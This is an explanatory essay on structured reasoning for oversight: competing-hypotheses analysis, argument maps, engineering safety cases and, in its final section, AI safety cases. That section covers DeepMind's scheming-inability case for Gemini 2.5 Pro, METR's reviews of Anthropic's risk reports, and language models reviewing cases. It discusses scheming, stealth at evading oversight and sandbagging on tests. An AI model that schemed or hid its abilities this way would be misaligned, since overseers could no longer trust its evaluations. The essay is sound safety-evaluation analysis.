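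In the speed-limit case, one hypothesis is that the cut reduced injuries and another is that they fell because the previous year had been unusually bad. The 20% fall is consistent with both, so it doesn't help to choose between them. The finding that similar roads saw no fall counts against the second. Comparing each piece of evidence with both hypotheses in this way helps show which evidence matters. Heuer's chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* calls the method "surprisingly effective" and recommends it for controversial issues, where analysts may want an audit trail.

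Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, ran a randomised test of the method with 50 British analysts, half of whom had just been trained in it. The analysts had to work out which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew each tribe's share of the population and how common 12 characteristics were in each, so the researchers could calculate the right answer. The table leaves out analysts whose written work was too unclear to classify.

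| What the analyst did | Trained in ACH | Not trained |
|---|---|---|
| Considered which evidence best told the tribes apart | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Took the tribes' shares of the population into account | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Relied only on evidence against each hypothesis, as ACH requires | 5 of 25 | 0 of 20 |
| Reached a conclusion consistent with their own analysis | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |
| Chose the most likely tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |

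The training made analysts think about which evidence was useful, but it didn't make them better at finding the answer. One likely reason is that ACH has no step for considering how probable each hypothesis was to begin with, and the trained analysts mostly ignored that information. Most of them also departed from the method by counting evidence in favour of a hypothesis, which was sensible because such evidence matters too. Of the 25 untrained analysts, 16 drew a table without being told to, so they hardly needed to be given one.

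Fifty people is a small sample, and real intelligence questions don't come with exact percentages. Still, the trial gives reason not to judge a structured method by how rigorous it looks. A reader could follow every step of a completed ACH table without noticing that it left out the starting probabilities.

### From maps to rival drafts

In 2016 IARPA, which funds research for US intelligence agencies, invited proposals for CREATE, a programme to develop online platforms where groups of analysts could reason together using structured techniques. IARPA chose four teams, and only the one from Melbourne went on to the second phase, according to Hunt Lab's *The SWARM Platform*.

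Van Gelder helped design the Melbourne team's method, but it doesn't depend on maps. Members of a group write rival analyses in ordinary prose, comment on each other's drafts, vote for the best one and improve it. *Improving analytic reasoning via crowdsourcing and structured analytic techniques* (2020) reports that professional analysts produced much better-reasoned reports this way than with their usual tools, with an effect size of 1.37. That effect is larger than any of the classroom effects, but the study compared two whole ways of working, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from structure and how much from collaboration. Better-reasoned reports also don't necessarily have more accurate conclusions.

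In another CREATE project, Stromer-Galley, Rossini and colleagues (2018) similarly found signs that a light structure supports good reasoning better than a rigid one. According to IARPA, about 100 Australian researchers used the Melbourne platform in April 2020 to write a report for the government on ways to relax COVID-19 restrictions, and finished in three weeks.

### Maps with hundreds of authors

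Mark Klein's Deliberatorium, developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, lets a large group build one issue-based map. Each contribution must be a single issue, idea or argument, and moderators check that its author has put it in the right place. In an early test, more than 200 students at the University of Naples spent three weeks mapping the debate about biofuels in Italy and contributed thousands of posts. Many of those posts would have repeated each other in an ordinary forum. A map has one place for each point, which makes it easier to see what the group has covered, but keeping it that way takes a lot of moderation.

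Kialo, a public debate website launched in 2017, is simpler to use. People add claims for or against a thesis, then claims for or against those, and readers vote on how much impact each one has. But this simple structure cannot group premises that support a claim only in combination. So "A cut would reduce injuries here" would appear as an argument on its own, and the premise that the city should do what reduces injuries would probably never appear. There seem to be no published trials of whether reading a Kialo debate improves people's judgement.

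Maps of contested questions can grow without any obvious limit. Joyce's *Your Attempt To Refute Argument Maps Will Not Work* responds to a critic who objected that even the claim that lockdowns hurt the economy raises questions about how much, compared with what, and how to weigh civil rights against welfare. Joyce replies that this branching is the point of a map, since each question gets its own box and its own evidence. That is a fair answer to the charge that mapping is impossible, because the questions exist whether or not anyone maps them. But an overseer with only an afternoon can't examine a thousand boxes, and a map doesn't show which ones deserve the time.

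### Would two people draw the same map?

Van Gelder notes that mapping the argument in a short text is surprisingly hard, even for philosophers. The Princeton students often treated premises that worked together as separate reasons, or vice versa, and left out important assumptions. In a school trial that van den Braak and colleagues describe, students drew sensible diagrams but used the types of box and link inconsistently.

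The best measurements of agreement between mapmakers come from computational linguistics, where researchers need reliable maps to train and test their programs. Andreas Peldszus and Manfred Stede asked 26 students with little training to map very short texts, about five statements long. Agreement on the whole task had a kappa of about 0.4. Three trained annotators later reached about 0.8 on similar texts. So people can learn to draw much the same map, at least in easy conditions. Most of these texts had been written for the purpose, with one clear main claim, and the annotators didn't have to supply unstated premises. Agreement on a long policy recommendation would probably be much lower.

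An AI that maps its own argument can choose among several defensible maps. It could, for example, show two premises that need each other as two independent reasons, and the argument would then seem to hold even if one of them were false. An overseer could ask someone else to map the same text and compare the two maps.

### What software can check on a map

Davies and colleagues point out that mapping software doesn't check what students type into the boxes or whether their arguments are valid. It could, however, run the exact checks for faults such as circular support, which work on maps as well as on argument graphs. It could also list unsupported claims and unanswered objections, and find most boxes that contain reasoning by searching for a short list of words such as "because" and "therefore".

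A program could apply the rabbit and holding hands rules by comparing words, but it would raise a false alarm if one box mentioned "injuries" and the next "casualties", and it would miss a change in the meaning of "similar". A language model would handle synonyms much better, though it might also miss the change in meaning. As with translations into logic, no exact check can show that a map is faithful to the original text.

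Sam Butchart and colleagues at Monash University avoided that problem in 2009 by giving students automatic feedback from a stored solution to each exercise. Students on the course improved by 0.45 standard deviations. This works for homework, but an overseer has no stored solution for an argument an AI has just written.

Software can also compare a map with its reader's opinions. Van den Braak and colleagues describe Convince Me, a program that calculates how believable each claim should be, given the links a user has drawn, and shows where the user's own ratings differ. In a study of 20 students, those who used the program had beliefs that matched their arguments better than those who used paper did, even in a later test without the program. It isn't clear whether the researchers assigned students to the groups at random. Such a program could help an overseer notice that they had accepted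 an objection without becoming less confident in the conclusion. But it wouldn't detect the mistake of someone who wrongly dismissed every objection, because their beliefs would still be consistent.

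## What do assurance cases check, and have they made systems safer?

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system has some required property. Engineers call it a safety case when the property is safety. It looks much like an argument map, but someone has to use it to decide whether a reactor, a railway or an aircraft may operate. Regulators have used safety cases for decades, so there is a long record to examine.

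### Why regulators asked for arguments

In the 1970s a British committee on workplace safety concluded that detailed rules had not made workplaces safe. According to *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016), the committee's reasons were that rules encouraged firms to comply without thinking and took so long to pass that they were often out of date almost immediately. Britain therefore began requiring operators to assess their own risks, choose their own precautions and explain why those were adequate. The approach later spread to offshore oil and gas, railways, defence and cars. The US Food and Drug Administration also asks for safety cases for infusion pumps.

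Testing can't replace the argument when failures have to be extremely rare. On an airliner, failures that would prevent a safe landing must happen less than about once in a billion flying hours. According to *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024), showing this by testing alone would take around 115,000 years. Engineers need other grounds for confidence, such as how they designed the software and how they looked for faults, and someone has to judge whether those grounds are good enough.

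### A small case, step by step

Most safety cases use one of two notations that British researchers developed in the 1990s, drawing on Toulmin's work. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) came from the University of York, and Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE) came from a consultancy called Adelard. The main parts of the two notations correspond closely.

| Part | GSN | CAE |
|---|---|---|
| A statement to establish | Goal | Claim |
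| The reasoning that links it to smaller statements | Strategy | Argument |
| A test report, analysis or other support | Solution | Evidence |

Both notations have rules about which boxes may connect, but the text in the boxes is ordinary language. Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024), in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*, illustrate the CAE style with a newly installed electric light. Their case grows roughly like this:

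1. The top claim is that the light is OK.
2. An argument divides this into three smaller claims: the bulb is OK, the switch is OK and the wiring is OK.
3. A "side-claim" adds that nothing else needs to be considered.
4. The electrician supplies evidence for each claim.
5. A reviewer attaches a defeater, or recorded doubt, to the side-claim. The light may work today and still fail soon, because the bulb, switch or wiring could wear out.
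6. The electrician answers part of the doubt by showing that the bulb is a long-lasting LED.

Nobody has dealt with the doubts about the switch and the wiring, so the defeater remains open. The side-claim and the top claim therefore both count as unsupported. To repair the case, the electrician has to define "OK", perhaps as working now and probably for the next five years, and then add evidence about the future.

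A program can do this bookkeeping exactly. It labels each claim true, false or unsupported and passes the labels upwards. If a smaller claim turns out to be false, the program marks the larger claim as unsupported, not false, because there may be other grounds for it. For example, a bulb that isn't an LED may still last for years.

In Dung's framework, an unanswered objection can make the opposite conclusion win, but here it only suspends the claim until someone investigates. That is a sensible default when the alternative is to keep an aircraft on the ground, though it also lets anyone delay a good case by raising doubts.

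### What Assurance 2.0 demands

The light example follows Assurance 2.0, Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby's stricter method. Every reasoning step must be deductive, meaning that the smaller claims and the side-claim together guarantee the larger claim. They argue that if the smaller claims only "strongly suggest" the larger one, the step is fallacious or a claim is missing, and the gap could hide a danger. In a case about hazards, the side-claim has to be that the engineers found all of them, so reviewers should look there for the remaining uncertainty.

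Assurance 2.0 also separates what someone measured from what they want to conclude. An accurate measurement can still lead to a wrong conclusion. During the Second World War, for example, the US Army Air Force asked statisticians where to put armour on its planes. Returning planes had 1.73 bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage and 1.11 in the engines, which seemed to favour armouring the fuselage. Abraham Wald realised that the figures covered only planes that had survived. Planes hit heavily in the engines had not come back, so the engines needed the armour.

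To judge how strongly evidence supports a claim, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend confirmation measures. One of these dates from wartime code-breaking by I. J. Good and Alan Turing. For a claim C and evidence E, it is:

log [ P(E if C is true) / P(E if C is false) ]

In the speed-limit argument, let C be "the cut works" and E be "injuries fell 20%". Suppose a fall that large is 90% likely if the cut works and 10% likely if it doesn't. The ratio of these probabilities is 9, so the measure, its base-10 logarithm, is 0.95. But after an unusually bad year, such a fall might be 60% likely even if the cut did nothing. The ratio is then 1.5, and the measure drops to 0.18. The drop measures how much objection B weakens the evidence, although somebody still has to estimate the 60%.

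Other measures use different estimates. Two of these measures must give the same value by Bayes' theorem, so a program can warn assessors when their estimates conflict. The measures also give more weight to varied evidence. After software has passed a thousand tests, another pass is expected, so it adds less support than a clean result from a different kind of analysis might.

Some doubts will remain. Engineers may accept them if the risk is small enough, but they have to consider how the doubts add up. For example, ten unresolved warnings from a program that scans code for faults might be acceptable when a hundred would not be.

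The final requirement is that the case be "indefeasible", meaning that no credible new information would change the decision. Engineers can stop once the case meets this requirement, but deciding that it does is a judgement about how hard they have looked for such information. Someone who had never thought about bulbs wearing out could have declared the light case indefeasible at step 4.

### What can software check?

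Clarissa, a set of tools for writing Assurance 2.0 cases, checks that a case has one top claim, that its parts connect, and that every branch ends in evidence, an assumption or an accepted doubt. It also tracks which defeaters (recorded doubts about the argument) are still open. But it doesn't interpret the claims, and it treats every reasoning step as sound until a person attaches a defeater. A case that nobody has read could therefore get the same result as one that experts have examined for months.

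The developers have also experimented with checking meaning. A language model rewrites each claim as an object, a property and an environment, such as "bulb, works, indoors". A solver for answer set programming, a kind of logic programming that can handle exceptions, then analyses the rewritten claims. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) describes this approach.

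In the light case, such a solver could detect an inconsistency if the top claim were about an outdoor light but the evidence came from indoor tests. Given a rule that every light needs a bulb, a switch and wiring, it could also report that the switch is missing from the case. But this only tests completeness against the rule, which doesn't cover wear. The translation into logic could also go wrong in the same ways as any other.

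### What went wrong in real safety cases

In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The Nimrod had a recent safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, reported in 2009 that the case was full of errors and had missed the key dangers. He concluded that a careful safety case would have prevented the accident.

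According to the review, many of those involved assumed the Nimrod was safe because the type had flown for more than 30 years, and they treated the safety case as paperwork. The contractor had left about 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified" when it presented the work as finished. A simple program could have listed those hazards and prevented the case from being marked complete, but it could not have made anyone look for a fire risk they didn't expect to find.

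In 2006, William Greenwell and colleagues found 45 fallacies of seven kinds in three other safety arguments. Graydon points out that none of the seven kinds is strictly formal. The last column of the table summarises Graydon's explanation of why a proof checker might not help.

| Fallacy | Number found | What a proof checker would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Using the wrong reasons | 16 | The author can write the bad inference into the case as a rule |
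| Misleading or ambiguous language | 10 | A symbol may be exact when the words that define it are not |
| Leaving out key evidence | 5 | The program doesn't know which evidence is key |
| Red herring | 5 | A bad rule can make an irrelevant premise count |
| Hasty generalisation | 4 | The program doesn't know whether the examples cover every case |
| Drawing the wrong conclusion | 3 | Evidence may not support the formula that someone bases on it |
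| Assuming the whole is like its parts | 2 | The program doesn't know how the parts interact |

Three arguments are a small sample, and the two reviewers each missed fallacies that the other found. But a solver would not detect the most common faults, which critical questions or a sceptical engineer might expose.

### Would formal logic have helped?

Graydon surveyed 20 papers, published between 1992 and 2014, that proposed formalising part of an assurance argument. Six of them stated or implied that machine checking would justify more confidence in the conclusions, but none gave substantial evidence for this. Only one tried to show that real cases contain the kind of error a prover could find, and it cited Greenwell's review, which had found other kinds. Two papers formalised GSN's drawing rules incorrectly, forbidding a connection between goals that GSN allows.

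In 2010, Rushby made the best argument for formal checking. Expert reviewers are scarce, and if a machine checks the logic, they can spend their time on questions that need expertise. Theorem provers had found subtle flaws in Rushby's own proofs, so it was reasonable to suspect that safety cases contained some too. Rushby later added that assessors could remove an assumption and see whether the proof failed, much as an overseer can delete an argument from a graph.

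Rushby also conceded that the benefit depends on how often real safety cases contain such flaws, and called for experiments to find out. Graydon credits Rushby as the only author in the survey to admit that the benefits were still a hypothesis, and suggests how to test this. Researchers could ask one group to look for both formal and informal fallacies and another only for informal ones, then compare how long the groups take and how many formal fallacies people miss. They should also measure how well managers and mechanical engineers understand a formal case. If formality makes it harder for them to understand why a system is safe, it could cause more errors than it prevents.

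Assurance 2.0 leaves less for a prover to do than Rushby's earlier proposal did. Separate tools handle complicated proofs, such as a proof that a program meets its specification, and their results enter the argument as evidence. The remaining logic is so simple that checking its validity amounts to checking how the boxes in the argument connect. Experts still have to judge whether each step is convincing, which takes most of the effort.

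### Can a number express confidence in a case?

Graydon and Holloway examined twelve methods for calculating how confident an assessor should be in an assurance case. They found that nine of the methods each gave implausible results on at least one example. They could not construct a fair test of the other three because the published examples were missing or unsuitable.

A common fault was that good evidence in one place hid missing evidence in another. Suppose a case covers 21 hazards, and its method averages the engineers' confidence that each one is controlled. They are completely confident about 20 of them but have done nothing about the last. The average is 20/21, or 95%, although the uncontrolled hazard could still kill someone. The result also depends on how the engineers divide up the hazards. If they describe the 20 controlled hazards as two broader ones, the average falls to 67%,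 even though the system hasn't changed.

Only two of the twelve methods came with empirical evidence. In one experiment, 31 students judged the strength of arguments on a five-point scale. The method's answers typically differed from a student's by 0.66 to 1.10 points, about as much as students differed from their own earlier answers. This is fairly encouraging, but the researchers used the same experiment to tune the method and to test it. For the other method, the evidence was a survey in which 13 of 21 safety experts agreed that it would make assessments more accurate. They had seen a presentation about the method but no data on whether it worked.

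Bloomfield and Rushby's first method multiplied the confidence in the smaller claims. Three claims at 90% each give 73%, so deleting one raises the result to 81%. They acknowledged this oddity but argued that deleting a claim the argument needs would break a deductive step, so the engineers would have to revise the case. In August 2025 they stopped recommending the method for general use.

Bloomfield and Rushby's replacement, described in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (2025), uses different formulas for different kinds of step. When two independent kinds of evidence support the same claim, it multiplies the doubts. In their example, engineers are 95% confident from testing that a program contains no unreachable code, and 90% confident from an automated analysis of the code. The doubts of 5% and 10% multiply to 0.5%, so the combined confidence is 99.5%. The method then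 multiplies this by confidence in the side-claim that the two kinds of evidence are diverse and independent. If confidence in the side-claim is 90%, the final figure is about 89.5%.

This is lower than the 95% from testing alone, so adding the analysis has made the engineers less confident. That seems wrong, because even if the two methods overlapped completely and the analysis added nothing, the tests would be as good as before. Bloomfield and Rushby's own formula for complete overlap gives 95%.

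For separate hazards, the new method takes an average weighted by risk, so with equal weights the 21-hazard example would again score 95%. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that their method escapes Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples. Their safeguard is to calculate a number only after people have judged the case logically sound, and a case with an uncontrolled hazard should fail at that stage. But then the protection comes from the earlier judgement, and a reader who sees only the 95% can't tell whether anyone made that judgement properly.

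People who favor numerical estimates and people who distrust them can both point to disasters. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, officials interpreted the phrase "fair chance" differently, and a number might have prevented the confusion. Before the Challenger space shuttle exploded in 1986, managers trusted numerical estimates of risk over their engineers' worries about seals in cold weather. Bloomfield and Rushby want to use the numbers mainly to compare arguments and decide where more work is worthwhile, which is easier to defend than using them to approve a system. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), researchers applied Assurance 2.0 to an AI system. They also found the numbers hard to produce, but thought that trying to produce them could improve the case.

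Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues (2025) propose an alternative that avoids numbers in *Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic*. Their method normally labels a claim true or false only if the evidence clearly points one way and its sources and methods are trustworthy. Otherwise, it labels the claim "uncertain". If uncertainty reaches the top claim, that is a reason to reject the case or do more work. This prevents 20 controlled hazards from hiding one neglected hazard, but it gives less help in deciding which of several uncertainties matters most. Hafver and colleagues have not yet tested the method on real cases.

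### Has anyone measured the benefit?

Habli, Alexander and Hawkins write in *Safety Cases* that there is only weak evidence that safety cases improve safety. They work at York, where GSN began, so they are unlikely to be hostile to the method. The main study of effectiveness they found relied on earlier literature and interviews, and they call reports of successful projects little more than detailed anecdotes.

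Interviews show why engineers like the method. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (Cheng, Goodrum and colleagues, 2018) reports interviews with nine practitioners and experts, who accepted out of 45 people invited. Seven said that the clear structure helped developers and assessors communicate. One analyst said that writing an argument down exposes assumptions that nobody has evidence for. The interviewees' biggest complaint was that large cases are hard to navigate and understand. Some also worried that manufacturers, who write the cases, could overlook or omit a danger. All nine could report only their impressions.

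Airliners have an excellent safety record, yet engineers have traditionally assured their software by following guidelines that specify what evidence to produce, without an explicit argument. This is awkward for supporters of safety cases, because it shows that a very safe industry can do without explicit safety cases for its software. But guidelines might not work as well for a new kind of system, for which nobody yet knows what evidence to require.

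The benefit of safety cases is hard to measure directly because serious accidents are rare, companies seldom share safety data, and few would pay to assure the same system twice. Safety cases also use money and attention that could go to other safety work, so they should be compared with the best alternative. Habli and colleagues outline a study of aircraft software that would compare a structured safety case with a detailed list of hazards and with the documents that existing guidelines require. Researchers would count safety incidents caused by the software over five years.

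They suggest a more rigorous argument might make little difference for the wheel brakes of a piloted airliner, which engineers understand well, but might reduce incidents for an unmanned aircraft that steers itself on the ground. Even there, too much formality could do harm by hiding uncertainties that are hard to express in symbols. They are unsure whether industry would pay for such a study, and think it is more practical to observe how engineers use safety cases on real projects.

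## What happens when assurance cases are written about AI, or reviewed by it?

AI companies adopted safety cases without waiting for better evidence that they work. In 2024, two groups of researchers proposed them for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. Feakins, Habli and Morgan point out in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) that both groups justified the idea by noting that industries such as nuclear power already used safety cases. Britain's AI Security Institute also made them a research topic in 2024, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include them in their safety policies.

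DeepMind has published a diagram of claims and evidence, while Anthropic publishes long risk reports that argue in prose that its models pose little risk. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the August 2026 report covers events up to 15 July. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the company's directors, can request an outside review of the report but had not done so.

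### DeepMind's argument about Gemini 2.5 Pro

In May 2025, DeepMind published a safety case about using its model Gemini 2.5 Pro inside the company. It concerned scheming, in which a misaligned model covertly pursues aims that its developers never intended. It is hard to show that a model has no such aims, so DeepMind argued that Gemini couldn't do severe harm even if it had them:

1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both top human-level stealth (skill at evading oversight) and basic situational awareness (knowledge of its own circumstances, such as how people monitor it).
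2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.
3. So it could not cause severe harm, even if it was misaligned.

This argument is valid, and a proof checker would accept it. The dispute is about the premises, which Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues reviewed in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) using Assurance 2.0, which Bloomfield helped create. The table gives some of their objections.

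| What the argument needs | DeepMind's support | Objection |
|---|---|---|
| People under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm | "Threat modelling and examples" | The paper gives no examples, and there are counterexamples |
| The company will oversee a model at least as closely as its staff | An analogy with employees | Checking less saves money, and a model may write more code than people can review |
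| Severe harm requires basic situational awareness | Expert consensus, citing two works | One of the two also describes failures that don't require it |
| Gemini lacks top human-level stealth | Five tests | Only two of them give meaningful support |
| Gemini lacks basic situational awareness | Eleven tests | In nine, the model must notice that it has to change a configuration file |

Six people worked on the review for about a day a week over three months, roughly four person-months. Each began by reading the case alone and writing down doubts. The team then examined the scope of the case, checked every step, modelled the system and listed ways it could cause harm. They also weighed the evidence and wrote three "counter-cases" arguing that the case did not justify its conclusion. They tried to show that the system was unsafe to deploy, to offset the bias of people defending their own work.

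### What counts as severe harm?

DeepMind's paper does not define "severe harm". Another DeepMind paper describes it as harm "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity" and leaves the exact threshold to society. The reviewers therefore chose their own threshold of a single incident causing more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties.

They then looked for cases where people under ordinary oversight had caused that much harm. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. By the reviewers' definition, this refutes DeepMind's premise. In their other main example, the trading firm Knight Capital released faulty code in 2012 and lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes. That is less than half the reviewers' own threshold,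 so it doesn't refute the premise.

Both incidents were accidents, so DeepMind could narrow the premise to deliberate harm. CrowdStrike would still count against the narrower premise, because a saboteur whose change looked like an ordinary mistake might not need much stealth. DeepMind has a better reply if "severe" means harm to humanity as a whole, since a costly computer outage might not qualify. But then the safety case would give no assurance about disasters on the scale of CrowdStrike's, and readers of its top claim would probably expect it to cover them.

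The reviewers also couldn't tell what the case covered. "Internal deployment" could mean use within DeepMind or throughout Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs Android and Search. The top claim doesn't mention scheming, so read literally it covers every kind of severe harm from a misaligned model. The tests mainly examined the language model, which is only one of eleven components the reviewers identified in a deployed system. The others include memory, tools and human reviewers. A model that couldn't work out on its own how people monitor it might find the answer in a document someone had put in its prompt.

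It was also unclear whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on deployment or meant it as research. The reviewers judged it by the standards for a deployment decision. That is harsh if it was a research sketch, which nobody would expect to include a full hazard log. But DeepMind's public summary, released with the model, cites the safety case, so readers could reasonably take the case for more than a sketch.

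### Weighing the tests

Two of the reviewers used confirmation measures, as Assurance 2.0 recommends, to judge how strongly the tests supported DeepMind's claims. They found the exercise valuable because it made them examine the evidence from different angles, but they report that its outputs "were not directly useful". The necessary probabilities were too subjective and the tests overlapped too much for exact figures, so they rated the support in words. They rated it moderate for the claim that Gemini could not reliably do the test tasks, but only weak for the claim that it lacked the corresponding abilities in real use.

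Sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test, is a particular problem for this method. A model that can't act stealthily will probably fail a stealth test, but so will a model that is hiding its ability to do so. If both are equally likely to fail, failure is no evidence of whether a model has the ability. DeepMind listed sandbagging as a limitation but gave no argument for ruling it out.

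### What did the structured review add?

When the reviewers compared their first notes with their final results, they found that the notes, pooled together, already contained many of the problems. They could also tell from the first reading that the case was incomplete. Reviewers with more experience of AI and safety engineering noticed more. The first reading isn't a clean comparison with the structured method, because the reviewers had studied that method the week before. Still, a few knowledgeable readers seem to have found much of what was wrong before most of the work began.

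The later stages even left out some good points from the first reading. For example, reviewers had noticed that DeepMind treated scheming as an ability a model either has or lacks, when it might be partial. They had also noticed that an argument about what the model can't do relied on assumptions about how well people would control it.

The structured work made the criticisms more specific. If DeepMind learns that nine of eleven tests involve configuration files, it knows what to add, whereas a complaint that the tests are narrow is hard to act on. The reviewers also attached about 20 defeaters, or reasons for doubt, to particular claims in the diagram. DeepMind had already raised about half of these but still expected its conclusion to hold. For those, the reviewers contributed mainly by insisting that DeepMind either answer each doubt or explain why the remaining risk was acceptable.

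Barrett and colleagues credit the structured method with revealing important concerns. Their account of the first reading suggests that much of this was due to the reviewers' expertise, and no other team spent four person-months on an unstructured review for comparison. They also say that, with closer contact, they could have rejected the case early and asked DeepMind for the missing information. An overseer with little time might do best to start with independent readings by several experts, and go on to the structured stages only if those experts don't reject the case.

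Speed matters because DeepMind meant the case to cover only Gemini 2.5 Pro and its immediate successors within four months. The review took three months and came out in April 2026, almost a year after the case. DeepMind clarified its top claim before the project started and had a chance to comment on a draft, but the published review includes no reply from the company.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

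Reviews by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, are less formal. They summarise Anthropic's argument in prose and then assess it. Unlike the team that reviewed DeepMind's case, METR has seen unredacted reports and other private material.

In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed with Anthropic's argument that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models posed a very low but not negligible risk of contributing to a catastrophe through sabotage. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, METR found the evidence generally clear but wanted more analysis in places.

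METR was more critical in May 2026. Anthropic had argued that the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research and development was very low. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. It kept that conclusion in an updated review that accounted for changes it expected Anthropic to make.

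So reviewers can reject a company's central argument without first redrawing it as a formal diagram. Nobody seems to have reviewed the same report in both ways, so it isn't known which approach finds more faults. Access to a company's internal material may matter more than the notation reviewers use. Barrett and colleagues spent part of their four person-months building a system model and a list of risks that DeepMind may already have had. The drawback of METR's approach is that outsiders can't check the parts of its judgement that rest on private material.

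### What safety engineers think is missing

Feakins and colleagues argue that AI researchers have borrowed the idea of a safety case but neglected much of the practice behind it. In established industries, engineers start the case when development begins and update it until the system is retired. AI safety cases mostly examine a finished model shortly before release. They point out that aircraft engines are safe because of decisions engineers made throughout development, and that tests are only part of the argument for their safety.

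They also criticise a published AI safety case for supporting the claim "poses no risk of novel cyberattacks" with evidence but no argument that the evidence is enough. Barrett and colleagues found the same gap in DeepMind's case.

Feakins and colleagues argue that if the reason for using safety cases is their record in other industries, leaving out the methods behind that record defeats the purpose. This is a fair point about consistency, but the record itself is uncertain. Habli also co-wrote the paper that found only weak evidence that safety cases improve safety. Engineers can also explain what each part of an engine is for, whereas a model's abilities emerge from training in ways nobody fully understands, so there may be less to say about why a model's design makes it safe.

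Developers make choices that affect safety. Feakins and colleagues give the example of changing a model's training to limit its ability to help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. A case that begins with the finished model's test results doesn't count such choices as evidence of safety or show whether the developer considered them.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has a more basic objection. He thinks writing safety cases makes developers reason worse, so they should concentrate on gathering evidence. Feakins and colleagues see this as the old problem of "paper safety", in which people write a document to justify a decision they have already made. They think starting the case early would help, though a company could also spend years building a one-sided argument.

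### Can language models find the weak points?

Because a review can take four person-months, researchers have tried using language models to do some of the work. In a 2024 study, Viger and colleagues had GPT-4 write 172 defeaters for two safety cases, one for a car's adaptive cruise control and one for the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider at CERN. One defeater was that the CERN case relied on a single system to detect dangerous losses from the particle beam.

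In *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026), Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner analysed two reviewers' scores for how well each defeater explained what was wrong, where and why. Each reviewer gave top marks to the "why" part of between two thirds and three quarters of the defeaters, but they hardly agreed on which ones. Cohen's kappa was 0.15 for the CERN case and slightly below zero for cruise control. The highest kappa for any part was 0.44. The scores also don't show how many real flaws GPT-4 missed.

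Rohlinger and colleagues then trained a program to do the scoring. They report that it improved agreement by about 40%, which is misleading because they tested it mainly on defeaters where the two reviewers had disagreed, so agreement between the reviewers was bound to look low. The program also gave top marks about 92% of the time for the "what" and "why" parts. A program that always gave top marks would agree with one reviewer whenever the two were split between the top and middle marks, and by the published counts it would have matched at least one reviewer about 93% of the time. The trained program's agreement with each reviewer separately was mostly close to chance.

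Other researchers have asked models to review whole cases. In *LLMs as Judges* (2025), Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues gave four published assurance cases to GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and collected 960 reviews. The models scored each case from 1 (perfect) to 5 (totally flawed), and their average scores were mostly close to 3. But agreement between models on particular cases was around zero, with values from −0.16 to 0.15 on a measure similar to kappa.

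One case, for a pump that lets patients give themselves painkillers, had two different claims labelled G3. The claim that the designers had dealt with the risk of overdoses had no evidence, and DeepSeek-R1 correctly reported this. The claim about doses that were too small did have evidence, but Gemini reported that both claims lacked it. All four models missed some unsupported claims and some duplicated labels. An ordinary program could find every duplicated label, which would help to avoid Gemini's mistake.

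The models also criticised cases for problems with supporting documents they hadn't seen. One of the researchers rated the reviews for usefulness from 1 (best) to 5. When the models had step-by-step instructions, their criticisms of the arguments themselves averaged between 2.7 and 3.55, depending on the model and prompt, which suggests a moderately helpful assistant. But the researchers had no list of known faults to compare the reviews with, so the models' error rate is unknown. All the models in these studies are now far behind the best, and newer ones may do much better. Researchers could test this by having experts plant flaws in safety cases and counting how many the models catch.

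Models can also supply the probabilities in a case. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* proposes using several copies of a language model as a panel of experts to estimate them, which the researchers say makes the estimates more reproducible. In their example, a fragment of a safety case has seven parts that must all hold, so 95% confidence in the whole fragment requires about 99.3% confidence in each part (0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95). If confidence in each part were 98%, confidence in the whole would fall to 87%, and a panel of models would have to be extremely well calibrated to tell 98% from 99.3%. The copies could also all make the same mistake.

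### When similar models write and review

Shared mistakes are a greater danger if one model writes a safety case and a similar model reviews it. Suppose the author makes a serious mistake in 10 of every 100 cases, and the reviewer misses 20% of serious mistakes. If the reviewer's misses are independent of the author's mistakes, about 2 bad cases in 100 will pass review. But if both models tend to miss the same mistakes, all 10 could pass.

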